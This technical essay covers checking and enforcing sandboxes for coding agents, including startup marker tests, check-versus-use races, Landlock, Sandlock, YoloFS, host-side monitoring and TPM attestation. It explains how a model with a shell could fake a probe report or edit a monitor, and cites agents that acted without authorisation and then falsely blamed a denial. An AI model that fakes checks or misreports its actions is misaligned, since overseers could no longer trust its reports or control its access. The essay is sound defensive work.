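Blocking individual commands can waste an entire run. Claude Code's file tools don't depend on its sandbox, so if the sandbox fails after startup, the model could edit code all night without being able to compile or test it. For scheduled work, refusing to start is usually better because the program that launched the job can detect the error and alert someone. To also catch sandbox failures that occur after startup, that program could first have the harness run a harmless command in the sandbox and stop the job if the command fails.

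The test has to run under the same account as the job. ZeroClaw warns that tools may work for a developer but fail in the background service, because the service often uses a different account. For example, the developer's account may belong to the group that can use Docker while the service's account does not.

### What deployment guidance asks for

Published guidance focuses more on which limits an agent should have than on what to do when one fails to start. The table separates requests for a setting, for a test of that setting, and for continued enforcement while the agent runs.

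| Publisher | Setting | Test | Continuing enforcement | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's AI Red Team | Block unapproved network access, writes outside the workspace and changes to configuration files | Validate sandboxes regularly | Limits that the operating system applies to every process | No |
| RAND | Apply hardening standards to servers and deployment environments | Check container configurations and behaviour | Monitor for unauthorised access and respond | No |
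| Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners | Fail safe by default; grant minimal privileges | Test agents in sandboxes before deployment | Authenticate continuously, with a policy decision for each action | No |

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* comes from a team that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. It describes its three main controls as mandatory, but tells organisations to adapt them to their own uses and risk tolerance. "Mandatory" therefore means strongly advised by professionals, not legally required.

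NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce the limit on writes because a harness can't monitor or control what a running command does. It doesn't say what should happen if that enforcement is unavailable, but running commands without a sandbox, as Claude Code and ZeroClaw can, would omit a control that NVIDIA considers mandatory. NVIDIA considers lists of forbidden commands somewhat useful as a backup in case the sandbox is misconfigured.

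Under the same guidance, users shouldn't be able to override a company's list of forbidden paths by approving access, and the harness should never save an approval for later. Droid's "Allow always" option does save approvals, by adding exceptions to the user's settings, but Factory prevents it from overriding a company's list of denied paths.

*Baseline Security Controls*, from the policy research organisation RAND, covers AI systems in general. The closest it comes to a startup check is its advice to test how containers are configured and how they behave at runtime. It lists this test only among the controls for products offered to outside users, while its controls for internal operations include hardening and monitoring but not the test. A company that runs coding agents for its own staff would have good reason to use it too, since a container with the wrong folder mounted is just as dangerous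 inside the company.

Of the three, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) deals most directly with failure. The centre wrote it with the US agencies CISA and NSA and the national cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK, and CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. The paper recommends that agents stop by default when a situation is uncertain and refer it to a human reviewer. It also recommends "graceful degradation", in which an agent keeps some functions when others fail.

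These two recommendations can conflict if an agent keeps working after losing its protection. Droid's `per-command` mode is a reasonable compromise, because it blocks commands that it can't isolate and keeps the tools whose actions it can still check. The agencies don't discuss a sandbox that fails to start, so applying their advice to that case is an interpretation. They also recommend that agents not be able to write to logs. This matters for a product like ZeroClaw, where the log may hold the only record that the sandbox is missing.

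The agencies also recommend the GenAI Security Project, from the software security nonprofit OWASP, and ATLAS, from the US research organisation MITRE, as catalogues of risks. For general principles of access control, they recommend *Zero Trust Architecture*, from the US standards institute NIST. They don't cite any of these for a rule about failed sandboxes.

None of this guidance is binding, but an employer can impose similar rules on its staff. In Anthropic's example for companies, one managed setting turns the sandbox on, a second makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start, and a third prevents the model from retrying blocked commands outside it. The third isn't enough alone because it applies only while the sandbox is running. Even with all three, developers can usually run their own commands outside the sandbox from Claude Code's shell prompt, as they could in any other terminal.

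## Why a passing check goes out of date

A passing startup check shows what Alice's harness could reach when the check ran. The harness may then run for hours, or for weeks if it is a background service, and its access can change at any point. Security researchers call this problem "time of check to time of use". A program checks a fact about a file, then acts as if that fact still holds, even though it may have changed in between.

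### The gap between check and use

*Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) describes the standard example, a program that runs as root but saves a file for an ordinary user. Root can write anywhere, so the program calls `access` to check whether the user may write to `/tmp/X`, then calls `open` to open the file. Between the two calls, the user replaces `/tmp/X` with a link to the system's password file. The program then opens the password file without having checked whether the user may write to it. Several versions of the terminal program xterm had this flaw.

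A startup check can fail in the same three steps, with much more time between them.

| Step | Program running as root | Startup check |
|---|---|---|
| Check | `access` reports that the user may write to `/tmp/X` | A test command can't change a marker in `~/Documents` |
| Change | The user replaces `/tmp/X` with a link | Alice switches the harness to full access |
| Use | `open` opens the password file | A command deletes `~/Documents` |
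| Usual gap | A fraction of a second | Minutes to weeks |

According to Bishop and Dilger, an attacker can exploit such a flaw only if there is an interval between the check and the use, and the attacker can change what the check relied on during that interval. With a startup check the interval always exists, because the model's file operations all come later, so the risk depends on what can change in that time and who can change it.

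Bishop and Dilger examine each directory along a file path. If someone untrusted can change any of them, the path may lead to a different file by the time a program uses it. Suppose the model is untrusted and the path is `/home/alice/shop/data/letter.txt`. The model can write in `shop`, so it could replace `data` with a symbolic link to `/home/alice/Documents`. If an unsandboxed tool approved the path before the swap and opened it by name afterward, it would open Alice's own `letter.txt` in `Documents`.

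A program can avoid this by opening the file once and using the descriptor from then on, because the descriptor still refers to the same file if the name is replaced. Bishop and Dilger ran a simple scanner on the source code of the mail program sendmail and found 24 possible gaps, five of which they confirmed by hand. One let a user trick sendmail into changing the permissions on somebody else's private file, and the next version fixed it by changing permissions through a descriptor instead of a name. A startup check can't use this remedy because it would have to hold open every file the model might access later.

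### What can change after launch

Most changes to a harness's access are legitimate, and the user makes many of them on purpose.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Permission mode | Alice switches to full access to finish an installation |
| Approved exceptions | She lets one command run outside the sandbox, or saves a rule that always allows it |
| Tool servers | She connects an MCP server, which has its own access to files |
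| Mounts | She plugs in a backup disk, and its files appear under `/media` |
| Symbolic links | A build script creates a link in the project that leads outside it |
| Child agents | The main agent starts a helper with different tools |
| Settings | Alice, the model or an update edits a file that the harness reads again |

In the command-line version of Codex, the `/permissions` command changes the mode during a session. If Alice switches from `workspace-write` to `danger-full-access`, later commands can change every marker that was out of reach during her startup check. A separate approval policy determines when Codex must ask the user. OpenAI defines full access as `danger-full-access` combined with the policy `never`, so Codex runs without a sandbox and never asks for approval. Codex also has rules that let commands with certain prefixes run outside the sandbox without changing the mode,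 so a check that looked only at the mode would miss these exceptions.

Claude Code's option to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox is a smaller change. Suppose a test suite fails because it can't write to a cache folder in Alice's home directory. If she approves the retry, the tests can write to the cache, but also read her SSH keys and delete her photos. Anthropic recommends adding just that folder to the sandbox's writable list instead. This gives the tests much less access, but it lasts into later sessions, while her approval might cover only one command.

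A harness could repeat the quick marker tests whenever someone changes the mode, connects a tool server or edits the settings. This would catch many of the changes in the table. But the harness gets no such signal when a new disk or link appears, and a helper agent may start and finish between two tests. Testing more often would shorten the time a change can go unnoticed but can't eliminate it.

### Predicting where permissions can spread

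Another approach is to work out beforehand whether any series of permitted changes could give the model access to a file. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that no method can do this for every system.

An access matrix is a table of permissions with a row for each subject, such as a user or a program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to that object. A fixed set of commands changes the table. A command can test whether certain rights are present before it adds or removes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. A right leaks if a command can put it in a cell that didn't contain it. A starting table is safe for that right if no sequence of commands leads to a leak.

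Suppose Alice has a diary and a notes server, a tool that searches her files. The model may use the server. This is the starting table, without the columns that don't matter here:

| | Diary | Notes server |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | own, read | own |
| Notes server | none | none |
| Model | none | use |

The example has two commands:

1. **Share:** a subject that owns a file can give any other subject the right to read it.
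2. **Fetch:** if a subject may use a program, and that program can read a file, the subject gains the right to read the file.

A startup check finds that the model has no right to the diary, and passes. Alice later decides that she wants to search her diary, so she uses Share to let the notes server read it. The model can now use Fetch:

| | Diary | Notes server |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | own, read | own |
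| Notes server | read | none |
| Model | **read** | use |

The model can read the diary even though Alice never gave it permission. She could have found this out before sharing. Harrison and colleagues suggest adding the new right to the table, removing the owner and any other subjects the owner trusts not to pass it on, and then looking for leaks. With Alice's row removed, Fetch still gives the model the right to read, so sharing the diary isn't safe. It would be safe if she first took away the model's right to use the notes server.

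A right can leak even if it lasts only a moment. Harrison and colleagues model indirect reading with a command that adds the right to read and immediately removes it. They count this as a leak, because a real system could copy the file's contents in between.

This example is easy to analyse because neither command creates anything. With three rows, two columns and three possible rights, the table has 18 entries, each either present or absent. It therefore has at most 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible states, and a computer could examine them all. If commands can create new subjects, the table can keep growing, and the search may never end.

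The proof shows that such a table can imitate any Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each subject represents one square of the tape and owns the subject that represents the next square, which keeps the squares in order. The rights that a subject has to itself record the symbol on its square, and an extra right marks the machine's position and current state. Each command carries out one move, and when the machine reaches the end of the row of subjects, a command creates another. The right that represents the machine's final state appears only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could always predict leaks could therefore predict whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, and mathematicians had already proved that no algorithm can do this for every machine.

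### Cases that an algorithm can decide

Restricting the commands can make the question decidable, which means an algorithm always reaches the right answer. It may still take too long to be useful.

| Restriction | How hard the question is |
|---|---|
| Each command performs a single operation | Manageable for one fixed set of commands; NP-complete if the method has to work for any set |
| No command creates subjects or objects | Complete in polynomial space, which probably means exponential time |
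| One particular system, by Jones, Lipton and Snyder | Time proportional to the size of the system |

No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly. The first two results come from Harrison and colleagues, and the third from *Foundational Results*, a chapter in a computer security textbook.

Harrison and colleagues concede that the single-operation case is unrealistic. It excludes most real systems. Even creating a file on Unix takes two operations, one to create it and one to record its owner.

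Their proof for that case also contained a mistake, which *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, found and corrected. The proof assumed that commands which delete things could be ignored. Deletions can matter, because under the 1976 definition, removing a right from a cell and putting it back counts as a leak. The conclusion still holds after the correction. Tripunitara and Li prefer to ask whether a right can appear in a cell that lacked it at the start, which is closer to what Alice wants to know. No general algorithm can decide that question either.

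Despite the theorem, people may still be able to prove that a particular sandbox is safe, as Harrison and colleagues say explicitly of individual systems. In an example from Tripunitara and Li, a user owns a file, and six commands allow users and files to be created without limit. Only one command grants the right to read, and the subject that grants it must already have it. Nobody has that right at the start, so nobody can ever get it, however large the table grows.

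Under a fixed policy, where a process may write only in the project folder and no operation can add a folder to its list, there are no changes to predict. Prediction gets hard when the harness can change its own rules, such as through approval prompts, editable settings and new tool servers. What the process may do then depends partly on what the user will approve later, which no algorithm can calculate.

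Real computers also have limited storage, so the number of possible tables is finite and the question is decidable in principle, though Harrison and colleagues point out that this doesn't make it easy to answer. Even a perfect answer would cover only the permissions in the table, and a bug in the harness could still open a file that every rule forbids.

### Checking every access

A system that checks each access as it happens doesn't need to predict later changes. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, describes a reference monitor, a component that decides whether to allow each access. Every access must go through it, nobody unauthorised may be able to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to verify that it works.

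The table applies these criteria to three ways of keeping a model out of `~/Documents`.

| Protection | Covers every access | Resists tampering | Small enough to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction in the prompt | No; nothing compares file operations with it | No; other text can override it | No; its effect depends on the whole model |
| A rule in the Read tool | Only calls to that tool | Only if the model can't edit the settings or the code | The rule may be, but the harness is large |
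| A kernel restriction on the process | The file operations that the restriction covers | Yes, unless the kernel has a flaw or the model can choose a looser policy | Partly; the restriction is small compared with the kernel |

An instruction can disappear during a session because a harness may replace the earlier part of a long conversation with a summary that leaves it out. Zhong and colleagues attribute 28 of their 290 reports to instructions lost this way, and another 38 to instructions that the model ignored.

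A rule in a tool doesn't disappear like that, but it leaves other routes open. In 77 reports, the shell was a way around the limits on the built-in tools. Filtering shell commands makes the check larger without fixing the problem. Zhong and colleagues count 120 default rules in Codex's filter, written in about 4,700 lines of code, and the filter still checks the text of a command instead of its effect on files.

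The kernel restriction comes closest to meeting Anderson's criteria, since a process can open a file only through the kernel. But it doesn't fully meet any of them, because Landlock doesn't yet control every file operation, and anyone who verifies it also has to trust the rest of the kernel.

### Restrictions that a process can't lift

Once a process has applied a Landlock policy or a seccomp filter to itself, it can add restrictions but can't remove the ones it has. Any process it starts inherits them. If a command can't write outside the project when it begins, a Python script that it runs ten minutes later can't either, even if the settings file has changed since.

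However, the restriction applies to the process, not the session. A harness that runs outside the sandbox can start one command under a strict policy and the next under a loose one, which is why Codex can switch modes halfway through a conversation. After a switch to a looser mode, a command that started under the strict policy stays confined.

The limit lasts for the whole session only if the harness is confined too. Wang and Zheng say that their sandbox, Sandlock, can apply its Landlock rules to an agent's own process after startup. The harness could then do its setup, apply the restriction to all its threads and run the marker tests before accepting a request from the user. Nobody could loosen the limit without restarting the harness, and a restart would run the startup check again. However, Alice would have to restart and lose her place in the session whenever a task needed another folder.

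Landlock checks the right to read or write a file when a process opens it, so a descriptor opened before the restriction keeps working afterwards. If the harness opens Alice's diary during setup and then restricts itself, a shell command that inherits the descriptor can still read the diary. A harness should therefore close descriptors it doesn't need before it applies the restriction, and mark the others so that the kernel closes them when a new program starts.

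Restricting file access does not remove what the harness has already read into the conversation. If that includes the diary, the model can still use it.

### Sandlock

A fixed policy can be hard to write because an agent's needs change as it works. For example, installing a project's libraries requires the network, but running its tests often doesn't. Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock to handle both fixed rules and decisions made while a command runs. Before the command starts, Sandlock uses Landlock or seccomp to enforce rules that don't depend on what the command does later, such as which folders it may write to. If a decision depends on details known only at the time, such as the address a program is trying to contact, the kernel pauses the system call and passes the decision to a supervisor, a separate process that Sandlock runs outside the restrictions.

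The supervisor could easily have a time-of-check problem of its own. To connect to an address, a program gives the kernel the location in memory where the address is stored. After the supervisor reads a permitted address there, another thread might replace it before the kernel reads it. Sandlock avoids this by copying the address, checking the copy and making the connection itself with that copy.

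Starting a new program needs a different solution, because the kernel has to read the original memory. Sandlock first freezes every other thread and process that could alter that memory, and refuses the call if it can't. Sandlock also looks up the addresses of permitted internet hosts once, when the sandbox starts, and keeps them, so a later change to a host's address record can't redirect a connection.

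A developer can supply a function that tightens the policy while the agent is working. In the installation example, it could remove network access when the test program starts. Wang and Zheng warn against using such a function to block programs by name, since hostile code can rename them.

They measured the cost on a workstation with a six-core processor:

| Measurement | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
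|---|---|---|---|
| Time to run a trivial command | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | About 44 times as long as with Sandlock |
| Writes per second to Redis, a database | 75,500 | 75,200 | About a quarter fewer than with no sandbox |
| Round trip for a small network message | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |

The Redis figures with and without Sandlock differ by no more than the normal variation between runs. The network delay occurs only when the supervisor handles each message, and 35 microseconds is negligible beside a model request, which takes at least a tenth of a second. For an agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute, Docker's startup time would matter much more.

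Wang and Zheng also ran ten tests of whether Sandlock allowed and blocked the right operations, including attempts to read and write outside the permitted folders. Sandlock passed them all, but ten tests by the developers are a sanity check, not a serious attempt to break in. They tried only a few common development tools, including `make` and `pytest`, and left a systematic study of compatibility for later.

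Sandlock needs version 6 of Landlock, which arrived in Linux 6.12, and won't run on older kernels. Alice couldn't use it on a laptop running Ubuntu 24.04 with its original 6.8 kernel. Version 6 can't block Docker's control socket, so anyone who relies on Sandlock to keep a model away from Docker should test that connection separately.

### YoloFS

Sandlock can hold back a command's writes until someone accepts them. Zhong and colleagues make this the central idea of YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that sits between the agent and the real disk. When a command deletes a file, YoloFS records the deletion and hides the file from the agent, but leaves the original on the disk. When a command changes a file, YoloFS puts the new contents in a separate store. At the end of the session, the user reviews the changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them. The agent can't commit its own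 changes.

YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. YoloFS avoids copying the whole disk by keeping a journal of changes and saving an old version of a changed file only when a later command modifies it again.

Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS controls reads as they happen. By default, when a command tries to open a file in the user's home directory, YoloFS pauses the command and prompts the user about that file. The user can allow or deny the access once, or set a rule for the folder. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies access. Landlock's restrictions can't be loosened for a running process, but users can loosen or tighten YoloFS's rules, and the next access follows the new rule. A rule change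 may make an earlier marker test out of date, but the agent can't change the rules, and the journal records each change for the final review.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on two sets of tasks. The first had 11 routine commands with hidden destructive effects, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. The second had 112 ordinary file operations, some of them outside the project folder.

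| Setup | 11 tasks with hidden effects | Success on 112 routine tasks | User interactions per routine task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | Agent undid the damage in 8; changes awaited review in 3 | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | Damage in 10; asked the user in 1 | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | Asked the user in all 11 | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | Damage in 10; asked the user in 1 | 96% | 1.3 |
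| Gemini CLI | Damage in 9; failed to run the command in 2 | 75% | 2.2 |

The most informative comparison is between Claude Code with and without YoloFS, because both used the same model. Nobody told the model to look for damage. In the formatter task with YoloFS, it saw the list of deleted files, went back to the earlier snapshot, read the script and called the script destructive.

Codex is harder to judge because, after its sandbox stopped each command, it asked to run the command without the sandbox. The request showed the command but not its hidden effects, so a user might well have approved it. On the routine tasks, Codex did as well as YoloFS, with the same number of interruptions.

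In the three tasks that Claude didn't correct, the damage looked like part of the job. One deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original. Claude noticed the deletion but considered it normal. YoloFS still held the change for review, so the files were safe as long as the user noticed the deletion.

The test projects had at most 41 lines of code, which makes an unexpected deletion easy to spot. After a long session on a real project, the list might contain hundreds of changes, and people who approve most permission prompts may approve it just as quickly. The researchers also told the agents to use shell commands for the routine tasks, so the results for those tasks don't show how well YoloFS covers a harness's built-in file tools.

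The review covers files that `git diff` leaves out, such as Git hooks and files outside the project, because YoloFS records changes to the whole filesystem. On a workflow that included building the Linux kernel, YoloFS was about as fast as an ordinary filesystem, apart from 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files at the end. But it holds back only changes to files, so if a command sends an email or deletes a database on another computer, discarding the session won't reverse it.

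## Who can vouch for the check

A startup check usually ends in a few lines of text, such as "all outside markers blocked", and Alice has to decide whether to believe them. The text might come from the model, the harness, a program outside the sandbox or the computer's hardware. These sources have different information about her files, and a model with a shell can interfere with some more easily than others.

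### Asking the model

The easiest check is to ask the model which files it can reach. The model can't inspect the sandbox directly, so its answer depends on the prompt, the results of its tool calls, and what it learned in training about similar products.

Harnesses differ in how much information they give the model. Codex builds its permissions message, which Bolin describes, from a template that combines stored passages about the sandbox mode and the approval policy. In January 2026, Ahmed Ibrahim made a change that builds the message from the harness's own sandbox and approval policies. It also removed a duplicate description from another part of the prompt, which might have contradicted the message. The change is preserved in the code history of *Agent IDE*, a modified copy of Codex. Ibrahim also planned a setting that would let people replace the message when they use a custom sandbox.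 A mistake in the replacement would mislead the model.

Willison quotes an early Codex prompt that listed "Work inside a sandboxed, git-backed workspace with rollback support" among the model's abilities. A fixed sentence like that is wrong whenever someone runs the program without its sandbox.

*Claude Code System Prompt* reproduces the prompt that Claude Code sent on 9 December 2025. The prompt gives the working folder, the operating system, the date and whether the folder is a Git repository, but it doesn't mention a sandbox. Claude may still have had information about one, because the capture leaves out the tool descriptions, where a harness can put such details. The capture also doesn't record whether the sandbox was on. Claude can also learn about limits by running into them. Anthropic says that when the sandbox blocks a network connection, Claude Code names the blocked host in the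 command's result.

No published study appears to have measured how accurately models report their own file permissions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence on agents' self-knowledge sparse. The closest benchmark may be *From Knowing to Acting* (2026), which tests whether agents recognise when they need a tool, not whether they know which files the tool can open.

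Research suggests that models predict their own behaviour poorly. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure, then compared the predictions with measured behaviour. When the models had only a description of the situation, the correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. But asking the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, so the models seemed to be describing AI assistants as a group. They also understated their own harmful behaviour compared with that of a generic agent.

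A model may report its file permissions better than it predicts its own behaviour, because the permissions are often stated in its prompt. Blandfort and Pawar's results matter more if Alice asks whether the model *would* open her diary. In their study, a separate model that read a record of the first model's past behaviour predicted that model's behaviour better than the first model did from the same record (0.28 against 0.19). By the same reasoning, Alice would learn more from a log of tool calls than from the model's assurance.

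### When the model runs the test

Asking the model to attempt an operation is better than asking for its opinion. To test Claude Code's sandbox, Anthropic recommends asking Claude to run a few commands, including one that tries to create `~/sandbox-probe` with `touch`. The user shouldn't type these commands at Claude Code's own shell prompt, which usually bypasses the sandbox, or accept an offer to retry a failed command outside the sandbox.

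The result still passes through a shell that the model controls, so the model could alter sandbox-probe's report without special skill. It could send the report through a program that deletes a line, or print an invented report without running the probe. ControlPlane leaves such tampering outside the tool's threat model.

A model can falsely deny access more easily than it can falsely claim it. To claim that it read a marker file, the model has to produce the random string inside, which it can't guess, but it can claim that the sandbox refused just by printing "Permission denied". Alice can therefore believe a report that the model reached her Documents folder, but she needs evidence from another source to believe that it failed. She can check for writes and deletions by looking at the markers from an ordinary terminal. A read leaves the file unchanged, so to check for one she needs a record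 of the attempt from the harness or the kernel.

Having the probe sign its report wouldn't solve this. The probe runs inside the sandbox under the same account as the model's other commands, so those commands could probably read the signing key too.

False refusals also occur outside tests. *The Agent Knew* (2026) describes agents that acted without authorisation, asked for permission afterwards, and then reported that a denial had stopped them.

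### What the harness can report

The harness is a better source of information than the model because it reads the settings and starts the sandbox. It can also run the marker tests itself, through the same code that launches the model's commands, so that the model never handles the results. But it can report its settings accurately and still apply them wrongly.

A fault that Bolin fixed in Codex, also recorded in *Agent IDE*, shows how this can happen. When someone approved rerunning a command with wider permissions, the approval could not include the sandbox settings that should still have applied. In the part of Codex that ran skills' scripts, those that declared no permissions could run without any sandbox, and those that did could lose their limited sandbox on a rerun or when Codex reused an earlier approval.

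Throughout this, the settings would have looked correct to a user who inspected them. A permissions message would have matched them, but that would have added little evidence, because both came from the same policy. Only a test of the rerun command could have revealed the problem.

The harness can also misreport what is running. In experiments by Li and colleagues, the identifier for a background task referred to a wrapper around the process, so the agent could report that a task had stopped while the process continued. If Alice stopped a task because it had too much access, she would have to check the operating system's process list to be sure the process had ended.

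Logs are also a weak point. Li and colleagues note that agents write their own audit logs, whereas a well-designed operating system prevents ordinary programs from altering the records of their activity. Adding a second model to review permissions doesn't fully avoid the problem, since in Li and colleagues' tests the reviewing model received text that the agent controlled.

### Looking from the host

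A check outside the sandbox can examine the process without asking it anything. On Linux, Alice could do this in four steps:

1. Have the harness run a harmless command that lasts a minute, such as `sleep 60`. Claude Code sandboxes each command separately, and a short one would end before she could look.
2. Find that command's process number from the host, for example 4812.
3. Read `/proc/4812/mountinfo` for its mounts and `/proc/4812/status` for its user ID and privileges.
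4. List `/proc/4812/fd` to find any files that it already has open.

The host reads these files directly, so the model cannot edit the results on the way. For a container, Docker on the host can also list the folders it mounted.

Neither position gives a complete view:

| Question | Test from inside | Observation from the host |
|---|---|---|
| Can a shell command open `~/Documents`? | Yes or no, for the files tried | Uncertain if Landlock is involved, because Linux doesn't display a policy's rules |
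| Does the file tool refuse a path that the shell can open? | Visible by trying both | Not visible, because the rule exists only in the harness's code |
| Did a write change the real disk? | Uncertain, because a container's copy can have the same path | Visible in the marker file |
| Does another process have the diary open? | Often hidden by the sandbox | Visible in that process's list of open files |
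| Did a command start a second container with more access? | Usually not visible | Visible in Docker's list of containers |

Virtual machines increase the difference between what a check can show from outside and from inside. In the Cowork case, a list of shared folders taken on the host should have shown the whole-disk mount that wasn't visible from the session's ordinary account. But a check on the host normally can't show which account a command uses inside the virtual machine or whether a sandbox there is working. Alice would need the host's list to learn which files were shared with the virtual machine, and a test inside it to learn which of those files a command could open.

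Disagreement between the mount list and a test run inside the model's environment is useful. If the list shows a folder as read-only but the test changes the marker there, the write must have taken a route that the list doesn't show, such as a second mount or a service on the host.

A monitor counts as outside only if the model can't change it. If the harness runs unsandboxed under Alice's account, the model can edit or stop a monitoring script in her home directory. A monitor that runs under a separate account or as root is harder for the model to change or stop. Li and colleagues likewise argue that an effective defence has to be a reference monitor outside the model.

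### Measured boot

The kernel supplies everything a monitor reads in `/proc`, so a tampered kernel could leave a mount off the list. Measured boot gives someone on another computer evidence of which kernel the machine started. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that, according to *AI Identity* (2026), records the host's boot sequence and configuration.

The record consists of hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, and changing one byte gives a completely different number. If the function is good, nobody has a practical way to build a second file with the same hash.

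When the machine is switched on, a small piece of built-in code runs first. Users have to trust this code, because nothing checks it. It hashes the next component, sends the hash to the TPM, and only then starts that component. The component does the same for the one after it, and the chain continues through the boot loader, the program that loads the kernel, to the kernel itself. Each hash is a measurement, and the TPM adds it to a register:

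**New value = hash(old value joined with measurement)**

Software can only add measurements to such a register, not set it to a value of its choice. The register normally returns to its starting value only when the machine restarts.

A toy example with two components shows why this is hard to cheat. Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so suppose the hash of a number is its remainder after division by 97. The register starts at 00. The boot loader's measurement is 4052 and the kernel's is 7310.

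1. **Boot loader:** joining 00 and 4052 gives 004052. Dividing by 97 leaves 75, so the register becomes 75.
2. **Kernel:** joining 75 and 7310 gives 757310. Dividing by 97 leaves 31, so the register becomes 31.

Suppose an attacker alters the boot loader, changing its measurement to 4053. The register then holds 76 after the first step. If the kernel is unchanged, the second step joins 76 and 7310, and the final value is 40 instead of 31. The order also matters, since adding the kernel's measurement before the boot loader's would give 02.

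The altered boot loader could send a false measurement of the kernel, but the TPM recorded the boot loader's own measurement before the boot loader ran. The false measurement would hide the change only if it took the register from 76 to 31. Finding one would take at most 97 guesses with this toy hash. SHA-256, a common real hash, has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so guessing is infeasible.

Measured boot only records what starts. It doesn't stop an altered kernel from running, and somebody still has to examine the record.

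### The signed report

Suppose Alice's company has a file server that should release documents to her harness only if her laptop started approved software. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the internet standards body IETF, divides the work among three parties. The laptop is the attester and produces the evidence. A verifier compares the evidence with a policy. The file server is the relying party and uses the verifier's result to decide whether to trust the laptop.

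The exchange has three steps:

1. The verifier sends the laptop a nonce, a fresh random number that it has never used before.
2. The TPM signs the register values together with the nonce, using a key that software on the laptop can't extract.
3. The verifier checks that the signature comes from a genuine TPM, that the nonce is the one it sent, and that the register values match those it expects.

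In the toy example, the verifier expects 31, so the laptop with the altered boot loader fails because it reports 40. Alice's laptop can also send a log of the separate measurements. The verifier repeats the calculation from the log, confirms that the result matches the signed value, and identifies which component changed.

Without the nonce, a compromised laptop could send a good report that it had saved last week. But the verifier has to supply the nonce before the laptop can answer. The IETF draft *Nonce Extension for CMP/EST* (2024) addresses this for digital certificate requests, which normally consist of a single message and need an extra round trip to get a nonce.

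The result also depends on the list of expected values. If the company forgets to add last night's kernel update, Alice's laptop fails the check even though nothing is wrong. If it forgets to remove an old kernel with a known flaw, a vulnerable laptop passes. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) includes the freshness of this list among the limits on such evidence, along with the quality of the hardware protection and trust in its manufacturer.

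### What the signature covers

A valid report is strong evidence that the machine loaded particular software and any settings the chain measured, but not that they are safe. *AI Identity* makes the same point about secure hardware environments, which "will faithfully execute whatever code" someone gives them. If the company approved a configuration that mounts `/home/alice` in the agent's container with write access, Alice's laptop would pass the check every morning even though her photos were exposed to the agent.

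The chain may not include the relevant settings. Alice's harness starts after the kernel, and its settings file is in her home directory, which ordinary measured boot doesn't measure. The registers also stay the same if she later connects a backup disk or starts a container with another folder mounted. A new nonce proves that the TPM signed the report recently, but its measurements may date from that morning's boot.

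Linux can continue measuring after boot with its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). An administrator writes a policy that selects files, such as all programs or every file that root reads. The kernel hashes each selected file before it is used, adds the hash to a log, and extends a TPM register as during boot. If the policy covered programs and someone replaced `bwrap` with a broken copy, the kernel would record the new hash when the copy ran.

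IMA measures file contents, not who may open the files. A mount is part of the kernel's current state, so adding one doesn't change any file's hash. If the model passes a command directly to Python, IMA would record only the Python interpreter, because the command isn't a file. IMA could measure the harness's settings file, but users edit that file freely, so it has no single expected value and the verifier would need rules about its contents.

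Researchers have tried for years to make attestation cover more of the running system. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) cites work by Sailer and colleagues that connected attestation to enforcing access policies, and an argument by Kil and colleagues that attestation must cover a running system's changing properties as well as its state at boot.

### Attestation for AI agents

Recent work applies these methods to agents, mostly those on servers. Many of the designs use a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer that the processor or cloud platform isolates and measures at startup. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built such a design for OpenClaw in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. They wanted to stop developers from falsely claiming that an agent's answers had gone through a guardrail, a program that screens messages or tool calls.

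One design puts an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program that handles everything entering and leaving the agent. The wrapper runs in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, an isolated environment that measures the wrapper when it loads. The developer's agent loads afterwards and stays private. For each answer, the enclave produces a signed document containing the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the question and answer. A user can compute the expected measurement from the public code and compare it with the one in the document.

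Jin and colleagues simulated three kinds of tampering. Verification detected all 10 attempts to change a line in the guardrail, all 100 to change the signed document, and all 100 to change the answer. Running in the enclave made the agent and guardrail about 34% slower on average, and producing each signed document took another tenth of a second. Their server cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for an ordinary one that could run OpenClaw, mainly because everything in the enclave has to fit in memory.

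Jin and colleagues warn that proof that the guardrail ran is not proof of safety. In the same experiments, the content guardrail, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe messages, and a developer can study the public guardrail to find ways around it. They also identify a risk that matters more for file access. The agent isn't part of the measurement, so if it can run arbitrary commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail while the measurement stays valid. They suggest letting the developer add only prompt text, which can't execute, but this would exclude many of the tools that make coding agents useful.

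The same design could prove that a particular startup check ran and produced a particular result. But a check inside an enclave would test the files available there, not those on Alice's laptop.

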